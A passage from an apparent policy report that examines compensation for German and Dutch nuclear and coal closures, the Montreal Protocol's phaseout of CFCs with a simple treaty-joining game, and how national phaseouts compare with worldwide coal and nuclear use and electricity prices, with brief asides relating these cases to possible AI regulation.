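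In March 2021 the government settled with all four companies for about €2.4 billion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Vattenfall would receive €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. According to Greentech Media, the payments to Vattenfall and RWE were mostly for electricity they could no longer produce, and those to EnBW and E.ON for investments made in 2010. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v Germany II*, an entry in the United Nations' database of investment disputes, records that the arbitration ended before the tribunal had decided whether Germany was liable, so the case doesn't settle whether a nuclear phaseout can breach the treaty.

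The settlement was worth roughly $3 billion, less than two years of the owners' lost operating profit as estimated by Jarvis and colleagues. It came ten years after the first closures and did not change the date of the last one. German law thus made the nuclear exit cheap for the state, and most of what the state did have to pay resulted from how the government changed policy between 2010 and 2011. If Merkel's government had left the 2002 schedule alone, the companies would have had no unusable allowances or wasted investments to sue over.

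### The Dutch refusal to pay

The Netherlands passed a law in December 2019 that bans coal power by 2030. The law gave owners years of notice but no compensation for the ban, even for the newest plants at Eemshaven and Rotterdam, which had been running for only a few years. RWE demanded €1.4 billion. The owners said that the government had invited them to build and that they had counted on about 40 years of coal power. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted taxpayers to cover bad investments, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague rejected the claims. It found that the owners should have seen a ban coming, according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

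RWE and Uniper, the owner of the Rotterdam plant, had also started arbitration against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty. German courts ruled that EU companies cannot use the treaty to take an EU government to arbitration. Uniper asked to withdraw its case in December 2022 and RWE in October 2023, according to the climate minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The two cases had by then cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million, according to *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* by SOMO, a research group critical of multinationals.

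The Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), the appeal court in The Hague, confirmed in June 2025 that the state owed RWE no compensation for its older plant, Amer. European human rights law requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. The judges weighed how severe the loss was, whether the owner could have foreseen it, how much notice the state gave and whether the coal ban served its purpose. Amer dated from 1993, and RWE had converted it to burn wood and other biomass with €2.3 billion in state support, so the loss was moderate at most. To assess whether RWE could have foreseen the loss, the court reviewed years of public statements made before the company bought the plant in 2009. Ministers had repeatedly said that coal was acceptable only if it fitted the climate targets, and one had warned in 2007 that coal plants' emissions were incompatible with those targets in the long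 run.

Amer was an easy case for the state. The same court's ruling against Uniper that day, over the much newer Rotterdam plant, is better evidence that a government can close a young plant without paying. The Dutch state does pay for some interventions. In April 2026, MLex's *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* reported that RWE could receive €331.8 million and Uniper €165.3 million for profits they had lost through a separate cap on emissions. The difference is most likely that the companies had more notice of the ban, which took effect several years after becoming law, while the cap took effect within months.

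The Dutch cases weaken but don't refute the claim that compensation is necessary. The country mines no coal and has few coal plants, and it did spend about $0.2 billion on closures. The new plants can burn coal until 2030, so their owners have not yet incurred most of the losses they claimed.

### Objections to paying

Critics object that compensation pays owners to close plants that were about to close anyway. Some of the German money probably went to such plants. One winner of the first auction asked for only €6,047 per megawatt, and one in the third round asked for nothing, so neither owner can have expected to earn much by staying open. When there was enough competition, the auctions limited this waste, because such owners could win with low bids. Market conditions have lately closed coal plants fast enough to meet Germany's targets, so the payments may have brought closures forward by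 only a few years. If so, the higher costs per tonne in the table are more accurate.

The objection is stronger for lignite. Thirteen of RWE's 16 units opened between the early 1960s and 1976. Local energy companies told the European Commission that these units had long since earned back their cost, and cited a paper by the Bundestag's research service that found it should be possible to close such plants without compensation. The German government answered that old lignite plants are cheap to run, so the market would not have closed them soon. That was plausible in 2020 and true during the energy crisis, but although it shows that RWE lost money, it doesn't show that the state had to compensate the company. The €2.6 billion is easier to defend as payment for a fixed timetable and for avoiding lawsuits.

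A second worry is that compensation rewards companies for investing late, when they should have known better. S&P Global (2020) reported that half of the capacity in the first auction was in modern units at Moorburg and Westfalen. But nobody would have built them for the payment, since the highest winning bid was €150,000 per megawatt, less than a quarter of what a new coal plant costs in Europe. The danger is greater where the whole package is generous. In Germany, Indonesia and Vietnam, total compensation per megawatt matches or exceeds the cost of a new plant. Nacke and colleagues warn that governments and companies that expect such money may build more coal plants. The remedy is to announce early that later investors will get nothing, which is roughly what the Dutch courts held. This would matter just as much to a government thinking of buying out AI companies.

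The complaint that workers are left out has the most evidence. RWE's compensation equals about €350,000 for each of its roughly 7,500 lignite jobs, but the money goes to the company. LEAG's deal does more for workers, because part of it covers the social costs of moving employees into new work, according to Clean Energy Wire. Regional money may also help workers' families for longer than severance would, if it attracts new employers. Most of that money hasn't been spent, so there is little evidence yet that it does. Governments still have a political reason to compensate regions rather than workers, since a state premier can hold up a national law.

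## The worldwide ban on CFCs

Compensation also helped to end CFCs, but the money went to poorer countries rather than to the companies that made the chemicals. In the mid-1980s factories were producing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use, and by 1992 they had moved the deadline for ending it in industrial countries forward to 1996. By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol.

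### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs would thin it. The British scientist James Lovelock had recently measured CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic, in amounts that suggested almost all of it ever made was still there. Molina and Rowland asked where it would end up. They concluded that it would reach the stratosphere, the part of the upper atmosphere that contains the ozone layer, and worked out how the chlorine it releases there would destroy ozone:

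Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

Manufacturers pointed out that nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. American shoppers began to avoid CFC sprays anyway, and some companies stopped using the gases. In 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in almost all spray cans, which had accounted for roughly half of the country's CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. The European Community, which already had ample spare production capacity, agreed only to stop adding more and to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent.

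The spray-can bans are poor evidence that a society will give up something valuable, because butane did the same job and cost less. The bans also didn't cover refrigerants, foams and solvents. Demand for these kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was heading back to its 1974 peak. Political interest faded, partly because the forecasts became milder. US National Academy of Sciences panels lowered their forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

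### An agreement before the proof

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted the ozone hole, because the models left out the clouds that form in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere. Chlorine turns into its destructive form on the surfaces of these clouds.

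Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denies in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole produced the treaty. Scientists had not yet established whether chlorine, solar activity or changing winds caused the hole, so the negotiators set it aside and debated models that forecast a slow global loss of ozone. The United States first proposed cuts of up to 95 percent, while the European Community, whose producers exported about a third of their output, wanted little more than a freeze. They compromised on 50 percent, and 24 countries and the Community signed the treaty in Montreal on 16 September 1987. The hole probably mattered more than Benedick allows, because it kept the subject in the news and made the forecasts easier to believe, but the treaty did not depend on knowing its cause.

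American aircraft were flying through the hole during the conference. Two weeks later the scientists announced that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. Governments then tightened the treaty twice in four years:

| Meeting | CFC limit in industrial countries | CFC limit in developing countries |
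|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | The same cuts ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996 | Unchanged |

### Schedules that governments could tighten

The treaty limits each country's production and its consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. The limits are percentages of the country's own baseline, initially its 1986 level. A country that made 100,000 tonnes that year, imported 5,000 and exported 25,000 would have had a consumption of 80,000 tonnes. The 1987 text would have allowed it to consume 80,000 tonnes a year from mid-1989, 64,000 from mid-1993 and 40,000 from mid-1998. Production and trade were practical to track, unlike leaks from individual refrigerators, because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs and customs officers could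 count shipments.

Each chemical counts toward a country's limit according to how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12, a refrigerant, has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a solvent, has 0.8. A country that gave up 8,000 tonnes of CFC-12 could therefore go on using 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. This let each government start with the uses that were easiest to give up.

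Most treaties bind a country to new terms only after it ratifies them, which can take years. Members of the Montreal Protocol can change the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a decision at one of their meetings, and the change binds all of them about six months later. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both the developing and the industrial countries is enough, though they have not needed to vote. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each country must ratify. The rule for changing schedules is the main reason a treaty that began by halving CFC use could end it so quickly.

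Industrial countries that stopped in 1996 could still request exemptions for essential uses. A use counts as essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and no acceptable alternative exists. The largest exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to deliver the drug. Treaty members approved the quantities each year, and requests dwindled as companies developed new inhalers. This narrow, time-limited exemption removed the best argument against a total ban, which was that it would harm patients.

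### Poorer countries and the fund

In 1987 developing countries used a small share of the world's CFCs, but demand for refrigerators in China and India was about to grow fast. If they had built an industry on CFCs, they could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem and that the substitutes would cost more.

The treaty lets a developing country that uses less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year meet its obligations ten years late. This delay was not enough for China and India, and both stayed out. In London in 1990, the rich countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that pays the extra cost of making products without CFCs. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $2 million and the factory would have spent $500,000 on new machinery anyway, the fund can pay the other $1.5 million. The fund started with $160 million for three years,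 with a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An executive committee with equal numbers from rich and poor countries runs the fund. The fund has continued after the CFC phaseout and now mostly pays for replacing the substitutes for CFCs. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

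### Trade with countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, a type of treaty rule called a non-party trade measure. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. From 1993 they also had to refuse refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products from non-members if they contained CFCs. The negotiators considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but later dropped the idea because customs officers could not have told which goods were made with CFCs. A non-member was exempt from the restrictions if it could show that it was meeting the treaty's limits. Several proposals for AI treaties copy these trade restrictions.

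The rule was meant to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and to make staying outside expensive. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that it changed the kind of problem governments faced.

### The joining game

Suppose N countries each decide whether to abate, meaning to give up CFCs. Abating costs a country *c*. Every country, whether it abates or not, gains *b* from each country that does, because all share the ozone layer. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins as well gets

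b(k + 1) − c,

and a country that stays out gets bk. Joining therefore changes its payoff by b − c. With N = 10, b = 1 and c = 5, it loses 4 by joining, however many others have done so. Nobody joins, and every country gets 0. If all ten joined, each would get 10 − 5 = 5. Each would gain from a treaty that none has a reason to enter, which is the usual difficulty with shared environmental problems.

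Now let a country outside the treaty lose *t* in trade for each member. Staying out is then worth bk − tk, and the gain from joining becomes

b(k + 1) − c − (bk − tk) = b − c + tk.

With t = 1 this is k − 4:

| Others that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no trade measure | Payoff from staying out, with trade measure | Gain from joining, with trade measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
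| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

No country joins alone, since it would lose 4. A country is indifferent once four others have joined and gains by joining once five have. The game has two stable outcomes, no members and ten members. With four members, each has only three partners and would rather leave. With five, each outsider gains by joining, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest.

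The remaining difficulty is getting the first five countries to join, and a minimum participation rule solves it. If the treaty takes effect only once six countries have ratified it, the early ones risk nothing, because they don't have to make cuts until the others have joined. The Montreal Protocol's rule required eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

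The result depends on the size of the trade loss. Even a country that faces nine members gains only b − c + 9t from joining, so with these numbers *t* must exceed 4/9, or about 0.44, for any country to join. The simple game also assumes that members lose nothing by restricting trade. If each member also loses 1 for every country outside, the gain from joining falls to 2k − 13, and a country joins only once seven others have. The threat to restrict trade is therefore least believable at the start, when there are many outsiders and members would lose the most by carrying it out, and most believable when only a few outsiders remain.

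It is hard to say how much the trade measure did in practice, because nobody can observe who would have stayed out without it. Every country eventually joined, so members rarely had to carry out the threat. The measure was not enough for China and India, which had large home markets and few exports containing CFCs. They knew about it in 1987 and still stayed out until the fund existed. It probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported cars and appliances and joined in 1992. In the game, the fund lowers *c* for poor countries and the trade measure raises the cost of staying out. Together they brought in countries that neither would have been certain to attract alone.

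### The American sums

The countries in the game are identical, but the real ones were not. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), uses estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in the late 1980s, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the 1987 treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
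| The United States makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit comes from fewer cases of skin cancer. The EPA expected the treaty to prevent more than five million American deaths from the disease by 2165. Forecasts that far ahead are rough, but the estimated benefit of acting alone would have to be about 65 times too high to change the conclusion.

For the United States, then, *b* was much larger than *c*, and it would have gained by joining even if no other country did. Suppose that five of the ten countries in the game are in this position, with b = 6. Each gains 6 − 5 = 1 by abating alone, so all five join. The other five, with b = 1, then gain by joining too, because there are already five members. Sunstein concludes that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol, and refused the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, largely because of each treaty's costs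 and benefits to the country itself.

This limits what the CFC case can prove about the inevitability claim. CFCs were productive for the companies that made and used them, and no company would have given them up then without a public decision. But if the EPA was even roughly right, countries lost nothing overall by the ban, and most gained a great deal. Like the British coal closures, the ban is evidence that governments can override a profitable industry, not that they will accept a large national loss.

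### Finding the substitutes

The ban would have been very different without replacements, most of which were not yet on the market in 1987. For refrigeration, chemical companies added hydrogen to the CFC molecule, which makes most of it break down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFCs still contain some chlorine and do limited damage to the ozone layer, while HFCs contain no chlorine. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in cars and refrigerators, needed new lubricants, redesigned compressors and years of toxicity tests, and at first it cost several times as much.

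Some users found that they could do without CFCs or similar chemicals. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, made from orange peel and similar sources. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, changed its soldering so that the boards no longer needed cleaning, and reported that this saved money. In 1988 the EPA expected that halving CFC use over ten years would cost about $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 it expected a complete phaseout by 1996 to cost about $2.45 per kilogram.

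In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit to panels of engineers that the treaty set up to assess alternatives. Many of the members worked for companies that used CFCs. They knew which uses their employers could end, and their reports gave governments the confidence to tighten the schedule. The stricter schedule then gave every other company a reason to look for alternatives. On this account, the certainty of a ban helped to create some of the substitutes. The companies that developed them expected to find some, however, because chemists had known about HCFCs and HFCs for decades.

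The HFCs used as substitutes do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members met their first targets. The fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries.

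### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont, the American company that had brought CFCs to market, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if credible evidence showed that the chemicals endangered health. It then spent eleven years opposing controls. In September 1986 it announced it would support an international limit on CFCs, and the industry's lobby group did the same. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel reported, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

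DuPont's reversal in March 1988 fits an explanation based on science. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, sat on the panel, and the company changed its position nine days after the report, with no other important event in between. Science explains the events of 1986 less well. Scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole, and forecasts of global ozone loss were no more alarming than in the 1970s, when DuPont fought regulation.

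James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasize DuPont's commercial interest in regulation. CFCs were an old product with many producers, low profit margins and no patent protection, and they brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. The replacements would be harder to make and would sell at a much higher price, so a ban would make the business more profitable for the few companies able to compete. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont expected to be among the leaders and shaped its position on regulation accordingly.

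Parson doubts that DuPont had any such lead in 1986, and the case of the British company ICI supports him. ICI was working on the same replacements and opened an HFC-134a plant in 1990, at about the same time as DuPont. If the hope of a new market had been enough to make a company support a ban, ICI should have wanted one too. But according to Benedick, it pressed the British government to resist deep cuts until the Montreal conference.

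DuPont and ICI differed most in the regulation they faced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on CFCs, and a court timetable required the agency to decide by 1987. Members of Congress were also drafting bills. American producers had lost their spray-can market in 1978 while European producers kept theirs, and they did not want that to happen again. A treaty would at least bind their competitors. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, stopped around 1980 when Ronald Reagan's election made regulation unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as the threat of regulation returned.

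The threat of American regulation therefore best explains DuPont's change of position in 1986, and the panel's report best explains its change in 1988. The prospect of a new market for replacements made both changes affordable. It also gave DuPont a reason to want a complete, worldwide phaseout, since cheap CFCs from abroad would have undercut its replacements. A company that earned most of its money from CFCs might well have kept fighting restrictions despite the report.

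### CFC-11 from nowhere

Countries have broken the rules. The largest early breach was by Russia, which admitted that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in December 2000. Smugglers also brought CFC-12 into the United States in the 1990s for owners of old cars, because a tax on CFCs had made the legal supply very expensive.

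A hidden breach of the ban came later. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to blow the bubbles in foam. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks it, but the leaks should shrink over time. Around 2010 the air contained roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroys about one part in 52 of it a year, or some 100,000 tonnes. If 55,000 tonnes leak into the air in a year, the total falls by 45,000, but if an unknown source adds another 13,000, it falls by only 32,000. Scientists who measure the air precisely enough can therefore detect new emissions without knowing where they come from.

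Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, higher than in the previous decade. A change in the winds that carry air to the stratosphere could also have slowed the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which meant that emissions in the north had risen. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also rose together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

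*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study used weather models to trace the origin of CFC-11 measured at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where levels jump when the wind blows from certain directions. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile asked Chinese foam makers what they used. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

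Nobody has traced the rest of the increase. Part of it may have come from elsewhere in China, and part from regions such as India, Russia and Africa, where few monitoring stations were close enough to detect it.

China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. Between 2018 and 2019 world emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly the level before the breach, and eastern China accounted for more than half of the fall. When NOAA (2021) published the results, Montzka said that the treaty had faced a serious test and seemed to have come through it. That is a fair judgment of the outcome, but China faced no formal penalty. Independent scientists discovered the breach, while the production figures that governments report under the treaty had shown no new production. Detection was also unusually easy, because the gas stays in the air for half a century and a few well-placed instruments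 can measure it.

A similar discrepancy remains unresolved for HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant. Countries still report lower amounts than scientists observe in the air. In November 2026 the members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for further analysis.

### The ozone layer in 2026

According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to present policies. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The next full assessment is due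 at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps the Antarctic air cold, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 level, the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

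A gap in the treaty itself is slowing the recovery. The limits don't cover ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, meaning as raw material for other chemicals such as HFCs and plastics. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that the use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the study. Refindustry, a trade publication, gives the study's dates for recovery over the middle latitudes:

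| Feedstock emissions from now on | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Present rate | 2073 |
| 0.5 percent of production | 2066 |
| None | 2065 |

The study measures recovery differently from the UN assessment, so its dates can be compared only with one another. Almost all of the delay would disappear if factories leaked as little as the negotiators had assumed, so the members could avoid about seven years of delay without banning feedstock use. They discussed feedstocks in 2025 but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks.

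Monitoring is the more urgent weakness, since monitoring exposed the CFC-11 breach. The WMO warned in September that the network tracking the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members discussed new stations in regions that have too few, particularly in the global South. They could not agree on how host countries would run the stations, and they put off a decision on measures against illegal trade until next year.

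## National phaseouts and worldwide use

The world generated more nuclear electricity and burned more coal in 2025 than in any earlier year. Reactors produced 2.7 billion megawatt-hours, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Coal demand reached 8.84 billion tonnes, and the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts a record 8.94 billion tonnes for 2026. The phaseouts in Germany, Italy, Britain and elsewhere removed far less capacity than the rest of the world kept or added.

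### What the stoppers held

According to WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear campaign group, five countries have run nuclear power plants and then closed them all: Italy in 1990, Kazakhstan in 1999, Lithuania in 2009, Germany in 2023 and Taiwan in 2025. Lithuania closed its Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of joining the European Union, so its exit was hardly a free choice. Britain is by far the largest country to have stopped burning coal to generate electricity.

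| Megawatts | Nuclear | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the countries that stopped | 35,132 (the five above) | 35,857 (Britain, since 2000) |
| Chinese additions | 43,327 under construction | 78,142 opened in 2025 |
| Present world fleet | 405,667 | 2,202,528 |

The figures for closed nuclear capacity come from the *Permanent Shutdown* table of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, and the other nuclear figures come from the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*. The coal figures come from *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026), a survey by Global Energy Monitor, a group that tracks power plants. The nuclear total for the five countries somewhat overstates their phaseouts because the IAEA counts every reactor a country ever closed, including prototypes. Even so, it is only about 7 percent of the nuclear capacity ever connected to a grid. China is now building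 more nuclear capacity than the five countries closed, and in 2025 it opened more than twice as much coal capacity as Britain had closed in 25 years.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 9 percent. At 17 percent, reactors would now generate about 5.1 billion megawatt-hours a year, 2.4 billion more than they do. All the reactors that the five countries closed would supply about 0.25 billion of that 2.4 billion if they ran at 80 percent of capacity, so phaseouts explain about a tenth of the lost share. Most of the rest is due to plants that nobody built, often because they cost too much or governments made them too hard to license.

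Coal pledges cover more capacity than coal closures, but they are less firm. The 65 national governments in the Powering Past Coal Alliance account for 11 percent of the world's coal power (Hoppe and Scheewel 2026, *Powering Past Coal Alliance*), and neither China nor India belongs. Even that share overstates the commitment, because it includes the United States, whose government ordered five coal plants to stay open in 2025. Worldwide, about 70 percent of the coal units due to retire that year did not. In the first half of 2026, owners retired only 4.9 gigawatts of coal capacity, the least in any half-year since records began in 2015 (Hummer 2026, *New data insights*).

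Other figures suggest that the world is slowly moving away from coal. The number of countries planning or building coal plants fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2025, and Global Energy Monitor found that coal power generation fell by 0.6 percent in 2025 even as capacity grew by 3.5 percent. In China and India, wind and solar power met most or all of the growth in demand. If coal does decline worldwide, cheap substitutes will probably be a bigger cause than pledges.

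The forecast for 2026 shows how easily the trend can reverse. In December 2025 the IEA expected coal demand to fall slightly in 2026. The conflict in the Middle East then cut shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, gas prices rose, and countries with spare coal capacity used more of it. The IEA also expects a strong El Niño to raise demand for cooling and reduce hydropower in parts of Asia.

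CFC production, by contrast, fell worldwide from about a million tonnes a year to almost nothing. The unexplained emissions that scientists found after 2012 equaled a little over 1 percent of that earlier output. No treaty comparable to the Montreal Protocol has been made to end nuclear or coal power. Some countries have stopped using them while others were free to continue, so their survival doesn't show that a worldwide ban would have failed.

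### How use moves across borders

A country that closes plants can still use the technology through imports. Italy buys French nuclear power, and imports replaced about a fifth of the nuclear output that Germany lost in the 2010s. Coal power is also traded across borders. Britain's carbon tax made imported electricity more attractive because foreign plants didn't pay it. In *The Impact of Unilateral Carbon Taxes on Cross-Border Electricity Trading*, Guo, Newbery and Gissey (2019) estimated that extra generation in France and the Netherlands undid about 16 percent of the resulting cut in British emissions.

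If electricity becomes more expensive in one country, a company may also expand a plant elsewhere, possibly one that runs on coal. In *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence in trade data that the EU carbon price had caused such shifts. But carbon prices were low in the years they studied and many factories received free allowances, so the result may not hold at today's prices.

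The least visible way a national phaseout raises coal use elsewhere is through the price. When one country stops buying coal, the world price falls a little and buyers in other countries burn more. Suppose a phaseout removes 100 million tonnes of demand. If each 1 percent fall in price makes other countries burn 0.3 percent more coal and mines produce 1.2 percent less, the extra burning offsets 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1.2), or a fifth, of the cut. Other countries then burn 20 million tonnes more, and world use falls by 80 million. If mines produced the same amount whatever the price, nearly all of the saving would disappear. The effect hardly applies to lignite, because little of it is traded between countries.

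Economists have estimated the combined effect of industry relocating and fuel prices falling. *The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared a dozen models in which rich countries cut emissions alone. Between 5 and 19 percent of the cut reappeared in other countries, 12 percent on average. These are model results for carbon policy in general, and a phaseout in one small country could shift a larger or smaller share abroad. Still, they suggest that most of a country's cut is not offset elsewhere, so the claim that bans merely move the activity abroad is mostly wrong for coal. Worldwide coal use continues mainly because other countries never stopped burning it.

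Phaseouts can also spread by example. Morocco got more than 60 percent of its electricity from coal when it joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2023. In 2025 it promised to end coal power by 2040 if it receives enough foreign support, and Hoppe and Scheewel report that experts attribute the promise to Morocco's membership in the alliance. Failed policies can spread too. In 2024 a representative of Spanish clean energy companies told Heatmap News that Spain was following Germany out of nuclear power. Spain's voters have since elected parties that want to keep the reactors.

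### The competitive penalty

Germany should have suffered a visible competitive penalty, since it has a large industrial sector and its neighbour France kept its reactors. The table gives approximate average wholesale prices for electricity:

| Euros per megawatt-hour | Germany | France | Italy | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38 | 39 | 52 | 49 |
| 2022 | 235 | 276 | 304 | 240 |
| 2024 | 79 | 58 | 108 | 85 |

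By 2019 Germany had closed ten of its 17 reactors, and its wholesale electricity was as cheap as France's. In 2022 French electricity was more expensive than German because corrosion had shut down about half of France's reactors at the worst point and France had to import power. German electricity became clearly more expensive than French only after that, and by 2024 the gap was about €21 per megawatt-hour.

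Most of the rise in German electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 came from gas and carbon. The price of gas rose from about €14 to €34 per megawatt-hour, which adds about €40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a gas plant. The EU carbon price rose by about €40 a tonne, which adds about €16 more. The total of €56 exceeds the €41 rise in the German price because gas plants don't set the price in every hour. The phaseout raised prices further by increasing the number of hours in which they do. The closures of the 2010s had added less than €2 per megawatt-hour, whereas keeping just three reactors open during the energy crisis lowered the price by almost €9.

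The price factories pay for electricity also depends on grid charges, taxes and exemptions. Germany spared its most electricity-intensive companies most of the surcharge for renewables, so households and smaller firms paid more of it. Britain kept its reactors but had the highest industrial electricity prices of any IEA member in 2023, about 50 percent higher than Germany's or France's. One reason is that gas set the British wholesale price about 97 percent of the time in 2021, according to *The role of natural gas in setting electricity prices in Europe* (Zakeri, Staffell and colleagues, 2023).

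At 2016 fuel prices, the carbon tax that helped to end coal power in Britain raised the running cost of the cheapest average fossil plant from about €26 to €39 per megawatt-hour. It may therefore have cost British electricity users far more per megawatt-hour than the early reactor closures cost German users. Unlike the money spent replacing reactors, much of the tax money went to the Treasury, which used some of it to compensate the heaviest industrial users.

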